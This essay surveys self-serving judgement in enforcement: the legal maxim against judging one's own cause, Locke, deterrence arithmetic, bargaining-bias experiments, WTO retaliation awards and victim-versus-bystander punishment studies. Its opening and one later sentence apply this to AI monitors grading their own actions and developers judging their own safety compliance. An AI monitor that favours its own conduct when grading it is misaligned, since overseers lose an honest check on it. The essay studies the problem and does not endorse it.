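# Self-serving judgement in enforcement and the case for independent, costly sanctions

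## Judging one's own case and the parts of an enforcement system

Self-serving judgement in enforcement is the tendency of people with a stake in a dispute to judge it in their own favour. Wrongdoers excuse what they did, and victims punish harder than a bystander would. An old remedy is to let someone with no stake in the dispute decide the verdict and the penalty. A further proposal is to require whoever imposes a sanction to give something up, so that nobody punishes for profit. Lawyers, philosophers and economists developed these ideas for disputes between people. The same problem now arises when AI agents penalise one another, AI monitors grade their own actions, and AI developers decide whether they have broken their own safety rules.

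English lawyers used to argue about judging one's own case in disputes over cattle. Suppose a farmer's cows get through a gap in his hedge and eat the neighbour's corn. The neighbour shuts them in a pound, an enclosure for stray animals, and demands payment for their release. The farmer thinks the price is absurd and offers less. The neighbour has every reason to overestimate the damage if he sets the price, and the farmer will probably remember the corn as thin that year if he sets it, so either man could get the sum wrong without lying.

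The law let neither the injured party nor the party who owed amends judge his own case. The legal historian Yale (1974), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, cites a rule for each. A lord could not claim, by long custom, a right to set whatever fine he liked for damage by straying cattle, because he would then be judging a wrong done to himself. The rule for the animals' owner appears in *Doctor and Student*, a sixteenth-century dialogue on English law. The doctor asks whether an owner may take his animals out of the pound if he has offered his neighbour sufficient amends and the neighbour has refused and kept the animals. The student answers that he may not, because he would be his own judge, and that he must sue to get them back even though his offer was sufficient.

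The neighbour in this story is the second party, the person or organisation that a violation directly injures. A third party is someone whose payoff the violation does not affect, such as a farmer from the next village. In self-judgement, the accused rules on their own conduct. A third party is not always independent. A bailiff who keeps a tenth of every fine has lost no corn, but he earns more when he convicts. A sanction is independent only if the person who decides it is neither the injured party nor the accused, and their income does not depend on the verdict.

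The general legal maxim is that no one may be judge in their own cause. Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century English judge, put it as *aliquis non debet esse iudex in propria causa*, but the idea is far older. Yale points to an imperial Roman decree of AD 376, and to the view of early English writers that a judgment takes three separate persons, a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. Courts sometimes enforced the rule strictly. A mayor of Hereford went to jail for hearing a suit over land he had leased to the plaintiff, even though the town's charter made him its only judge. Courts were less sure how much of a stake was too much. Thomas More, as Lord Chancellor, heard a case in which his own son-in-law was a party, and ruled against him. Lawyers of the time did not think kinship disqualified a judge, and the maxim's exceptions have been disputed ever since.

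### Locke's argument for an indifferent judge

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) makes the same worry part of a theory of why governments exist. It starts from a state of nature, in which people live under a moral law but have no common government. Locke argues that this law would be useless if nobody had the power to enforce it, and that since nobody outranks anybody else, everyone must have that power equally. Every person therefore has a right to punish wrongdoers, including those who never harmed them.

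Locke allows punishers to inflict only what is proportionate to the offence, judged by calm reason, which is as much as will serve for "reparation and restraint". Everybody has the right to punish for restraint, but only the injured person has a right to reparation. A magistrate can therefore waive a criminal's punishment but not the reparation owed to the victim.

Locke then considers the objection that if everyone may punish, people will judge their own cases. Self-love will make them partial to themselves and their friends, and passion and revenge will make them punish others too harshly. He agrees, remarking that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will scarcely be just enough to condemn himself for it. But he denies that an absolute monarch is the cure. A king is also a man, and a king whom nobody may question is a judge in his own case with a multitude at his command. Locke prefers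 the state of nature, where a person who judges badly at least has to answer for it to the rest of mankind.

Locke's own remedy is to supply three things that, later in the book, he says the state of nature lacks: a settled and known law, a known and "indifferent" (impartial) judge, and enough power to carry out a correct sentence. The known law is needed partly because bias is not the only source of disputes. In *The Essential John Locke*, Mack imagines that Bea draws so much water to irrigate her land that Abe's watermill downstream stops turning. Whether she has wronged him depends on who had a right to the flow, and two honest people could disagree about that. An impartial judge with no rule to apply would be little better placed to decide.

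In the passage about the judge, Locke writes that people go too far in their own cases, but that negligence also makes them "too remiss" in other people's. This makes the remedy harder, because the farmer from the next village bears no grudge but also has no particular reason to act. Locke adds that offenders tend to resist, which makes punishing them dangerous and sometimes fatal for whoever tries. Removing the judge's stake therefore removes a motive to punish too much, but also much of the motive to punish at all, so somebody has to give the indifferent judge a reason to do the work.

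Locke offers this as common sense about human nature and gives no cases, though experimenters have since measured how victims and bystanders punish. Thomas Hobbes, whom Yale quotes, made an argument that relies less on psychology. He too presumed that people act for their own benefit and so are unfit to arbitrate their own causes. But he argued that even if one party were perfectly fit, fairness would entitle the other to be judge as well, and the dispute would remain unresolved. I think this applies even when the victim is honest, because the farmer has no reason to take his neighbour's word for the value of the corn, even if the figure is exactly right.

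None of this shows that the indifferent judge has to be a government. According to the essay *Anarchy, State and Utopia, Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State*, the libertarian theorists Robert Nozick and Murray Rothbard both thought Locke reached that conclusion much too quickly. An arbitrator whom both farmers trust would fit Locke's description of the judge, though perhaps not his demand for power to enforce the sentence.

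### Five parts of enforcement

Handing enforcement to an outsider involves several separate decisions, and people can get some of them right and others wrong. In the cattle case, somebody has to decide whether these were the cows, whether their owner was at fault, and how large the penalty should be. The money could then go to the neighbour, the judge or the village chest. Imposing the penalty is a burden, since someone must catch the cows, feed them and perhaps face an angry owner. Finally, there is the check on the enforcer, meaning whoever can overrule or punish a judge who decides badly.

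Different people can easily hold these parts. A stranger might give the verdict while the neighbour still sets the fine. A stranger might also decide both and keep the fine, which would give him a stake in every conviction even though no cow had trespassed on his own land. Locke's monarch gives the verdict, sets the penalty and has the power to carry it out, with no check on him.

A sanction can be costly to the person punished, because it hurts, or to the punisher, because it uses up the punisher's money, time or safety. A $4,000 fine that the judge keeps hurts the farmer but profits the judge. If the neighbour instead stops buying the farmer's milk and walks five miles every morning for someone else's, he loses time each day, though he may barely hurt the farmer. The case for costly sanctions concerns the cost to the punisher, because pain to the offender does nothing to discourage a judge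 from convicting too readily.

Economists often add the expense of imposing a punishment to the harm it does to the person punished. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell treat fines as costless to society because fines only transfer money. In *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), they count imprisonment as costly both because prisons are expensive to run and because prisoners suffer in them. That total is useful for designing a penal system, but it doesn't show whether the person passing sentence gains or loses from the punishment.

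### How large a penalty should be

Locke wanted a punishment severe enough to make the crime "an ill bargain to the offender". Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, turned this idea into rules. The punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. The less certain or more delayed the punishment is, the larger it must be, because the profit is usually certain and immediate while the punishment is neither. It should be no larger than these and his other rules of proportion require.

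In modern notation, let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch and penalise a violator, *S* the size of the penalty, and *g* the violator's gain. The violation does not pay when

*p × S > g*

This is the deterrence condition. It assumes that people calculate, and that they treat a one-in-four risk of losing $4,000 as equivalent to losing $1,000 for certain. A smaller expected penalty would deter people who dislike risk. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, revived the economic study of enforcement with the similar assumption that people offend if they expect to gain more than they would by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Bentham had already answered the objection that people moved by passion do not calculate. He argued that everyone calculates, some less exactly than others, and that people do so most when they are moved by the desire for money.

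A different measure starts from the harm, *h*, and sets the penalty at

*S = h / p*

Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected, so the fine is $4,000. The average fine per act then equals the harm, and a person will commit the act only if it is worth more to them than the harm it does. Where imposing a fine costs the public an amount *k*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, add *k* to the fine, making it *h / p + k*, where *h* is the harm and *p* is the chance of detection. The formula leaves out the offender's own legal bills because the offender already bears them.

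Their numbers fit the cattle example quite well. Suppose the cows do $1,000 of damage, the neighbour can trace it to the right herd one time in four, and mending the hedge would cost the farmer $700. Any penalty above $2,800 ($700 divided by 0.25) then makes mending the hedge cheaper than leaving the gap. The harm-based penalty is $4,000 ($1,000 divided by 0.25). A penalty of $1,000, which only covers the damaged corn, costs him $250 on average, so he leaves the hedge as it is.

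If the neighbour now demands $3,500, whether that is over-punishment depends on the measure. It is three and a half times the damage, so anyone who thinks only of compensation will call it extortion. It is also $700 more than the least that would get the hedge mended, but $500 less than the harm-based figure. Bentham made much the same complaint in *The Rationale of Punishment*, where he called the maxim of proportion "more oracular than instructive" until someone explains how to work the proportion out. So an experiment in which victims punish harder than bystanders doesn't by itself show that the victims punish too much. The bystanders could be the ones in error, as Locke's remark about negligence would suggest.

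The penalty needed to deter can also be larger than the harm-based one. If leaving the gap were worth $1,500 to the farmer, deterring him would take a penalty of more than $6,000. The harm-based penalty would stay at $4,000, so he would rationally leave the gap and pay when caught. An economist may accept that, since the farmer gains more than the neighbour loses. But anyone who thinks the farmer has no right to let his cows into the neighbour's corn, however much he gains from it, will want the penalty to meet the deterrence condition.

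Both formulas take correct verdicts for granted, and here the judge's bias does damage that is easy to miss. Mistaken acquittals weaken deterrence for an obvious reason. Polinsky and Shavell explain that mistaken convictions weaken it too, because they shrink the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect to pay. Write *a* for the chance that a judge acquits a guilty person and *c* for the chance that a judge convicts an innocent one, with both equally likely to come before the judge. The deterrence condition becomes

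*(1 − a − c) × p × S > g*

With the $4,000 fine and errors of 20% each way, a farmer who leaves the gap pays $800 in fines on average. If he mends it, he still pays an average of $200 in wrongful fines. Mending the hedge would therefore save him $600 in expected fines but cost $700, so he leaves the gap. The bracket falls to zero if the farmer judges himself and always acquits, which makes *a* equal to 1, or if a neighbour judges him and convicts every farmer he accuses, guilty or innocent, which makes *c* equal to 1. In either case no fine, however large, gives the farmer a reason to mend his hedge.

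## How a stake in the outcome distorts judgement

People who judge their own case more often favour themselves sincerely than brazenly. Two people can look honestly at the same evidence and each reach the verdict that suits them. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) recounts a study of a rough football game between Princeton and Dartmouth, in which the psychologists Hastorf and Cantril showed students from both universities a film of the game and asked them to note the fouls. The Princeton students saw Dartmouth commit more than twice as many fouls as Princeton. The Dartmouth students counted about the same number on each side, and fewer than half as many by Dartmouth as the Princeton students did.

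Self-serving bias is the tendency to see whatever favours oneself as fair or true, even when trying to be accurate. Thompson and Loewenstein gave 42 business students, in 21 pairs, a wage dispute between a steel company and its union. The students all read the same five pages and privately wrote down the wage that a neutral third party would think fair. Those playing the union put it at $10.61 on average, and those playing management at $10.46. Under the rules of the exercise, that 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. Pairs who could not agree went on strike. Strikes averaged 7.4 days and lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair wage were further apart. A seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000, so together they lost far more than the 15 cents were worth.

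### The motorcycle case

About 95% of civil lawsuits settle before trial. Trials cost both sides money, so economists wondered why the remaining cases do not settle. One standard answer was that each side makes random mistakes when predicting the court's decision. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, suspected that these mistakes are biased in a predictable direction and tested this with a simulated lawsuit.

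In the simulation, one participant plays a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision, and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has the same pages. A Texas judge who also read them set the award at $30,560, which the experimenters keep secret until the end. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the payments in a later version of the simulation. Before negotiating, each participant writes down a fair settlement and a guess at the judge's award, and earns a $1 bonus if the guess is within $5,000. The defendant starts with $10 and pays the plaintiff $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement. They have 30 minutes to agree, and every five minutes without a deal costs each side 50 cents in legal fees. If they never agree, the judge's award stands.

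In the early runs, pairs whose guesses lay far apart were less likely to settle. This did not prove that the bias caused the failures, because a stubborn person might both expect too much and refuse to compromise. So Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when the pairs learned their roles. Half learned them before reading the file. The other half learned them only after reading it and writing down their estimates, so they had no side to favour as they read.

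Konow (2005), in *Blind Spots*, reanalysed the results for 47 pairs who knew their roles from the start and 47 who learned them late. In the first group, defendants predicted an award of about $23,900 and plaintiffs about $42,500. The judge's figure lay between the two, so each side erred in its own favour. In the second group, the gap disappeared. Defendants predicted slightly more than plaintiffs, though the difference could easily be chance. Thirteen pairs (28%) in the first group failed to settle, compared with three (6%) in the second. Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained, so greed during bargaining cannot account for the difference between them.

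The bias could enter when people read the arguments, remember them, or weigh them. After negotiating the motorcycle case, participants in the 1993 experiments recalled more of the arguments for their own side and rated those arguments as more important. Weighing may matter most, because Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the timing experiment in a computer laboratory and found that self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of assigning roles early on settlement.

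### Attempts to remove the bias

Warning people about the bias, the simplest remedy, did not work. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, and Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes two of their failed attempts with the motorcycle case. In one, participants read a paragraph explaining the bias and took a short test of their understanding. Their predictions stayed as far apart as before, and they settled no more often. They came to expect the bias in their opponents but apparently believed themselves immune. In the other attempt, participants wrote an essay arguing the opponent's case. This pushed their predictions very slightly further apart and did not change the settlement rate.

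Asking people to criticise their own case worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the lawsuit with 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their course grades. About half of them had to list the weaknesses of their own case after reading the file. In the 26 pairs who did not do this, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. In the 23 pairs who did, the gap was $4,676 and only one pair failed to settle. Their legal costs were also about half as high, at $13,478 against $27,308.

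Besides asking for a list, the instructions in that experiment told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants that judges often award more. Some students may have adjusted their guesses to follow the hint. The list probably accounted for most of the effect, since a plain warning had achieved nothing before, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

The exercise might also do less for people who judge their own cases. It narrowed the gap between two predictions of a judge's award, but a farmer setting his own fine has no outside decision to predict and must rely on his sense of what is fair.

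### Sincere bias and strategic overclaiming

A plaintiff who demands $60,000 may believe that she deserves it, or she may be bluffing in the hope of getting $40,000. Rewarding accuracy or punishing lies should discourage bluffing, but it will have little effect on someone who already believes what she says.

The motorcycle experiments can separate sincere bias from strategic exaggeration because participants made their predictions in private. Landeo points out that a plaintiff might inflate her prediction to draw a better offer if she knew the defendant would see it. In these experiments the defendant never saw it, and inflating it could only lose her the bonus. The bonus was small and covered only the prediction of the award, so secrecy was the only safeguard against exaggeration in the answers about fairness.

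In an experiment by Gächter and Riedl (2001), which Konow also reanalysed, people bargained for more than they thought was fair. Pairs took a general knowledge quiz and then bargained over about $18, having read that in the past the better scorer had earned twice as much. When asked what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, winners gave themselves 64.0% of the money and losers gave the winners 61.6%. In their opening offers, winners asked for 71.6% and losers offered them 52.4%. The gap between the offers was eight times the gap between the beliefs, so anyone who saw only the offers would have greatly overestimated the bias.

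Konow tried to measure how much of their own selfishness people believe to be fair. His participants earned money in pairs by preparing letters for a mailing. Both members of a pair prepared the same number, but one might arbitrarily be credited with 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 cents. Konow paid 24 outsiders a fixed fee to divide other people's earnings, and 87% of them split the money exactly in half. When 36 of the better-credited workers divided their own pair's earnings, they kept 59.2% on average. Konow then unexpectedly asked them to divide the earnings of two strangers in the same unequal position. They had nothing to gain from this second division, but they gave the better-credited stranger 55.8%.

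Konow attributes about 60% of the excess they had taken for themselves to self-deception, since they applied most of the same rule to strangers, and the rest to plain self-interest. Some may have repeated themselves only to avoid looking like hypocrites, which would inflate the estimate of self-deception. Konow thinks his estimate is more likely too low, because such a simple task gives people little room to rationalise. Either way, the outsiders on a fixed fee closely matched the previous section's definition of an independent judge, and their decisions showed no measurable bias.

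Third parties can also be biased if they have taken a side. Moore and colleagues (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, had people value a company as advocates for one side and then value it again impartially. The partisan role still biased their impartial valuations, even when they were paid for accuracy. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgements leaned towards the side they were working for. A role can therefore distort judgement even when no money depends on the verdict, which is relevant to AI monitors that grade their own actions.

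Professionals also seem prone to self-serving judgement. Stark and Milyavsky write that earlier research found lawyers and law students prone, on average, to overconfidence and to self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent one side. *More Than a Feelin'* cites research in which psychologists who believed the prosecution had hired them gave defendants higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own for setting pay. The union presidents chose districts with higher salaries than the board presidents did, and strikes had been more common where the two lists differed most. Autor warns that such answers may be strategic, although the researchers had promised confidentiality.

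A survey of American bankruptcy courts is weaker evidence than it looks. Landeo reports that 60% of lawyers said they always complied with the rules on fees, while only 18% of judges said that lawyers always complied. But each judge sees many lawyers, so even if 60% of lawyers did always comply, a judge who dealt with any of the other 40% could truthfully say that lawyers do not always comply.

### How large is the bias?

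The 1995 figures are probably too high for a general estimate. When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated that experiment, early knowledge of roles again made settlement less common, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing explanations fit the data, now gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, because the result went the same way and self-serving weighting of arguments explained it. It seems reasonable to conclude that the bias exists, but its size remains very uncertain.

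The bias also depends on how open the facts are to interpretation. Thompson and Loewenstein found that extra background information about a dispute pushed the two sides' ideas of fairness further apart. Gächter and Riedl gave their pairs a clear precedent, two-thirds for the winner, and found a fairness gap of only 2.4 percentage points, small enough to be chance. Knowing the quiz result did not make failed bargaining more common either. Of the pairs who answered the fairness question after learning the result, 16% failed to agree, against 23% of those who answered it before the quiz. The settled, known law that Locke demanded therefore helps limit the same bias as his indifferent judge.

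Even an impartial judge does not remove the problem, because people decide how to behave by predicting what the judge will do, and those predictions can be biased. *Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) models this mathematically. In the model, a potential injurer who underestimates the damages a court would award spends less on preventing accidents, and bias on either side makes disputes more likely.

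Whether this matters in practice depends on the size of the error. The farmer from the previous section faces a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and can mend his hedge for $700. Defendants in the 1995 experiment who knew their role early underestimated the judge's award by about 22%. If the farmer underestimated the fine by the same proportion, he would expect it to be about $3,130, or $780 after allowing for the chance of detection, and would still mend the hedge. He would leave the gap only if he underestimated the fine by more than 30%.

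### Claims and awards at the World Trade Organization

Outside the laboratory, claimants seldom make private predictions for a bonus, so the best available measure of self-serving judgement is often the gap between what an injured party demands and what a neutral body allows. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between states, publishes both figures. If a state loses a case and does not change its policy, the injured state can ask to retaliate by a stated annual amount, usually by raising tariffs. If the other state objects to the amount, arbitrators set the limit. Retaliation must ordinarily be equivalent to the trade the injured state has lost.

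The arbitrators' decisions in four well-known disputes give these amounts:

| Dispute and year of decision | Claimant | Claimed per year | Allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| European rules on banana imports, 1999 | United States | $520 million | $191.4 million |
| European ban on hormone-treated beef, 1999 | United States | $202 million | $116.8 million |
| European ban on hormone-treated beef, 1999 | Canada | C$75 million | C$11.3 million |
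| American tax breaks for exporters, 2002 | European Communities | $4,043 million | $4,043 million |
| American limits on online gambling, 2007 | Antigua and Barbuda | $3,443 million | $21 million |

In four of the five claims, the injured state asked for more than the arbitrators thought justified. Those four requests ranged from 1.7 times the arbitrators' figure, for the United States over beef, to about 164 times, for Antigua. These are famous disputes, not a random sample, so an average would mean little.

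Self-serving bias cannot explain all of the gaps. Arbitrators are unlikely to offer a state more than it asks for, and a state that asks for too much risks little beyond some credibility. A government with an accurate view of its losses would therefore still have a reason to inflate them. The states' claims are opening offers, and Gächter and Riedl's pairs show how far opening offers can differ from what people believe.

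Some of the difference also comes from disagreements about what to count. In the banana dispute, the United States included lost sales of American goods, such as fertiliser, to Latin American banana growers, and the arbitrators excluded them. Antigua assumed that, to comply, the United States would have opened its whole online gambling market. Most of the arbitrators assumed it would have opened only online betting on horse races, a far smaller business. The United States put Antigua's annual loss at no more than $500,000, so each side's estimate differed from the arbitrators' figure in its own favour, as the plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates did in the motorcycle case.

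The European claim that the arbitrators accepted in full fits the laboratory findings on ambiguity, though one case proves little. Forbidden export subsidies fall under different rules, and the arbitrators let Europe base its claim on the value of the American tax breaks instead of on its own lost trade. That left less guesswork about how trade would have gone without the violation.

Knowing whether a government believes its claim or is merely bargaining would require the estimates its own economists made before its lawyers drafted the claim, and governments have little reason to publish those. For the state facing the penalty, the claimant's sincerity matters less than its power to set the amount. If Antigua could have set the penalty itself, the United States would have faced $3.4 billion of retaliation a year, whether or not Antigua believed the figure.

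## Why injured parties punish harder than bystanders

Antigua had to ask arbitrators for permission, so nobody knows what penalty it would have imposed on its own. In the laboratory, experimenters can let injured people choose the penalty and charge them for imposing it. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) did this in *Third-party punishment and social norms* to compare the penalties that victims and bystanders impose for the same offence.

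The main comparison used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can do better by not cooperating. Two students start with 10 points each. Each decides whether to keep the points ("defect") or give all 10 to the other player, and the experimenters triple every gift. If both give, both end up with 30 points. If only one gives, the other finishes with 40 and the giver with nothing. Defecting always leaves the defector 10 points better off and the partner 30 points worse off.

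Both players then receive 20 more points, which they can keep or spend on punishment. Every point they spend takes three from the target. In one condition players can punish their own partner, so they are second parties. In the other they can only punish a member of another pair, whose choice did not affect their own points, so they are third parties. The students play anonymously and only once in each condition, so anyone who cares only about money would not pay to punish. Players decide in advance how much they would deduct for each choice the target might make.

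Ninety-four students each played in both conditions. The first condition influenced how they played the second, so Fehr and Fischbacher compared only the first condition each student played, giving 48 second parties and 46 third parties. The third-party column shows what third parties did when the target's partner had cooperated.

| | Second parties | Third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Share who punished a defector | 67% | 59% |
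| Average points spent on punishing a defector | 8.40 | 3.09 |
| Average penalty for a defector | 25.2 | 9.27 |
| Average penalty for a cooperator | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Victims were only slightly more likely to punish than bystanders, but they punished much harder. Those who punished spent an average of 12.6 points as victims and 5.3 as bystanders. When the defector's partner had also defected, bystanders spent an average of only 1.43 points, apparently because they thought it less serious to defect against another defector.

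### Measuring the penalties against the offence

The victims spent 2.7 times as much as the bystanders, which seems to fit Locke's expectation that victims over-punish, but their penalties were smaller than the harm. The punishers' plans covered every choice the target could make, so the chance of detection was 1. The victims' penalty of 25.2 points was therefore more than enough to deter defection, which gained the defector 10 points, but less than the harm-based penalty of 30 points. Polinsky and Shavell's formula would also add the 8.4 points that the victims spent on punishing, which raises the harm-based penalty to 38.4 points and makes the victims' penalty more lenient by comparison.

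A single bystander's punishment was too weak to cancel the gain from defecting. Defectors gained 10 points and were penalized 9.27, but bystanders also took 1.8 points from cooperators, so a defector could expect to lose only 7.5 points more than a cooperator. When the partner cooperated, a defector finished with 30.7 points and a cooperator with 28.3. If a second bystander had punished as hard, cooperators would have finished with more points than defectors.

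The penalties bystanders choose are a poor standard for judging those that victims choose, because anyone who considered the bystanders' penalties fair would have to accept that people should profit from cheating.

Some second parties were harsher than the averages suggest. A third of the second parties did not punish the defector, and the rest deducted an average of 37.8 points, more than the 30 lost through the defection. A defector punished by one of them could reasonably complain, even though defectors as a group lost less than the harm they did.

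In Fehr and Fischbacher's other comparison, with 92 students, the victims' penalties did exceed the harm. The students played a dictator game, in which one player has 100 points and decides how many to give to another who has none. Gifts are not tripled in this game, so each point the dictator keeps is worth as much to him as it costs the recipient. For every 10 points by which the gift fell short of an even split, recipients took 13.6 points from the dictator and bystanders took 6.2. By the harm-based measure, victims therefore took too much when the offender simply kept money that they thought should be theirs, and too little when he did three times as much harm as he gained.

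### How well the finding holds up

Victims also punished harder than bystanders in most later experiments, but the size of the gap varied. *Second vs. Third Party Punishment under Costly Monitoring* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014) repeated the prisoner's dilemma with 22 students in Heidelberg. Against a defector whose partner had cooperated, victims spent 7.6 points and bystanders 6.0, a difference that could easily be chance. One bystander was enough to deter defection in this experiment, because a defector could expect to lose about 14 points more than a cooperator. Twenty-two people are too few to overturn the original result, but the paper also cites an experiment by Leibbrandt and López-Pérez in which bystanders punished as severely as victims.

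In earlier comparisons, victims usually played in groups of two and bystanders in groups of three, which could have skewed the results because people punish differently when they have an audience. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) used three players in both conditions and had 111 men make the punishment decisions. The men still punished more often, and spent more, when they were the victims.

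Hechler and Kessler, in *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment*, also found that victims punished more than bystanders in an online study of 302 Americans. Victims spent an average of 1.05 of their five money units on punishment, and bystanders spent 0.58. That ratio of 1.8 is between the 2.7 in Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma and the roughly equal punishment by victims and bystanders that Leibbrandt and López-Pérez found.

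### What victims want from punishment

Victims might punish harder because they have more reason to teach the offender a lesson. Crockett and colleagues tested this by letting people punish in secret in some rounds of a game. The punisher and another player could each entrust five Swiss francs to a trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee could return half of it, a quarter or none. The punisher could then pay to reduce the trustee's earnings. In some rounds the trustee received a message about the punishment, while in others he never learned of it and could not work it out from his earnings.

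Both victims and bystanders paid to impose secret penalties, which cannot teach anybody a lesson, and victims paid more. They spent even more when the trustee would find out, so they also wanted to teach a lesson. Afterwards, the punishers rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 out of 5 and retribution at only 1.75. The men who admitted to wanting retribution had not spent more on secret penalties. People who punish out of anger may sincerely believe that they are protecting future victims, which would make their bias hard for them to notice.

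Envy may also explain why victims punish harder. Each point a dictator keeps widens his lead over the recipient by two, because he has one more and the recipient one fewer, but widens his lead over a bystander by only one. People who dislike being poorer than others would therefore punish harder as victims, even without any special grievance. Live Science's *We Punish Out of a Desire for Fairness, Not Revenge* describes an experiment in which some players took 20 cents from their partners. When the thief ended up no richer than the victim, victims punished at a background rate unrelated to cheating, but the rate more than doubled when the thief ended up richer.

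Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, replied that such experiments do not separate inequality from the loss of being robbed. In his experiment, people did not reliably punish a player who got ahead without taking anything from them. Hechler and Kessler report that 75% of his participants punished when the inequality came at their own expense and 18% when it did not.

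Crockett and colleagues' results are also evidence against envy as the reason victims punish more than bystanders. Victims spent more on secret punishment only when the trustee had chosen to cheat. In some rounds a computer determined that nothing would be returned, which left the trustee just as rich as if he had cheated, and victims and bystanders then spent about the same. Envy still seems to explain some punishment by both groups. In Hechler and Kessler's experiment, a dice roll sometimes replaced the split proposed by the player dividing the money. Both victims and bystanders punished players who became rich because of the roll, even those who had proposed an even split.

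### Victims who would rather have the money

In Fehr and Fischbacher's study, victims could only punish or do nothing. FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2014), in *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself*, gave victims more choices, and the usual result reversed. One player proposed a division of $10, such as $9 for himself and $1 for the recipient. PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014) lists the recipient's options: accept, cut the proposer's share, split the money evenly, raise their own share to match the proposer's, or reverse the proposal.

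Recipients most often raised their own share and left the proposer's alone, even after an offer of $1. Reversing that split would also have given them $9 but left the proposer with $1, so they passed up a chance to punish at no cost to themselves. When participants decided on behalf of another recipient, they chose the reversal significantly more often. Further experiments, in which more than 500 people took both roles, showed the same pattern.

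In *Why we don't always punish*, Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019) confirmed across five studies with 1,010 participants that punishment stopped being the most popular choice once full compensation was available. Locke similarly held that everyone has the right to punish, but only the injured person has the right to seek reparation.

However, the experimenters paid the compensation in FeldmanHall and colleagues' game, and neither option cost the chooser anything. MDLinx's *This is your brain on injustice* describes a game in which players had to spend their own chips to compensate a victim or punish an offender. They punished more often than they compensated, and spent more on punishment when they were the victims. Victims may forgo revenge when somebody else compensates them, and otherwise want the offender to suffer. Outside the laboratory, the offender usually has to pay the compensation,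 so a victim who asks for the money back is also asking for a penalty.

### Whether bystanders punish at all

Laboratory experiments may also overstate how much bystanders punish. Participants who are given money and a list of possible deductions can guess that the experimenters expect some punishment, and may punish to appear to care about fairness. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, designed an experiment to remove such artefacts, and found that victims still punished but witnesses did not. According to the news report *The enemy of my friend* (2013), the witnesses felt envy of the offender's gains rather than moral anger.

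Pedersen and colleagues ran a second experiment to explain why earlier ones had found more punishment by bystanders. They concluded that people are bad at predicting how they would react to an offence they only imagine. Fehr and Fischbacher's students also committed to their decisions before learning what the target had done, though with real money. Five later experiments used insults instead of unfair payments. People whom a stranger insulted became angry and punished him, and people who saw him insult a friend reacted the same way but less strongly. Only one of the five experiments found any punishment on behalf of another stranger.

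Bystanders in public places are similarly restrained. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (2016) describes a field experiment with 404 observations of passengers who saw someone break a social rule. About 14% or 15% rebuked the violator directly, whether the violation was small or large. Passengers felt angrier about the large violation and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand, but they were no more likely to deliver one. This resembles the negligence that Locke described.

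Researchers still disagree about why bystanders punish. Krasnow (2016) doubts that people evolved to punish for the good of the group regardless of the cost to themselves, and argues that bystanders punish because they expect the offender to mistreat them next, which would give them a personal stake. On the other side, *Children across societies punish unfairness* points to evidence that adults in many societies pay to punish unfairness towards others, and to new work with children. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) takes the same side, judging by its title.

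The size of a penalty matters more for enforcement than the motive behind it, but that size is uncertain. The 9.27-point penalty may be closer to the maximum a single unpaid stranger would impose than to the typical penalty.

### How retaliation escalates

When two children trade blows, each often insists that the other hit harder. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, found that both may be honestly reporting what they felt. Six pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers through a motorised lever, with instructions to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by roughly 40% with each turn.

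People feel a force as weaker when they produce it themselves than when it comes from outside. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) analyses a task in which people feel a push on one finger and then try to reproduce it by pressing with the other hand. They consistently press too hard, but this error disappears when they set the force with a joystick or slider.

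Retaliation follows the same arithmetic. Suppose that each side returns *k* times the harm it has just received. After *n* turns, an original harm *h* has become

*h × kⁿ*

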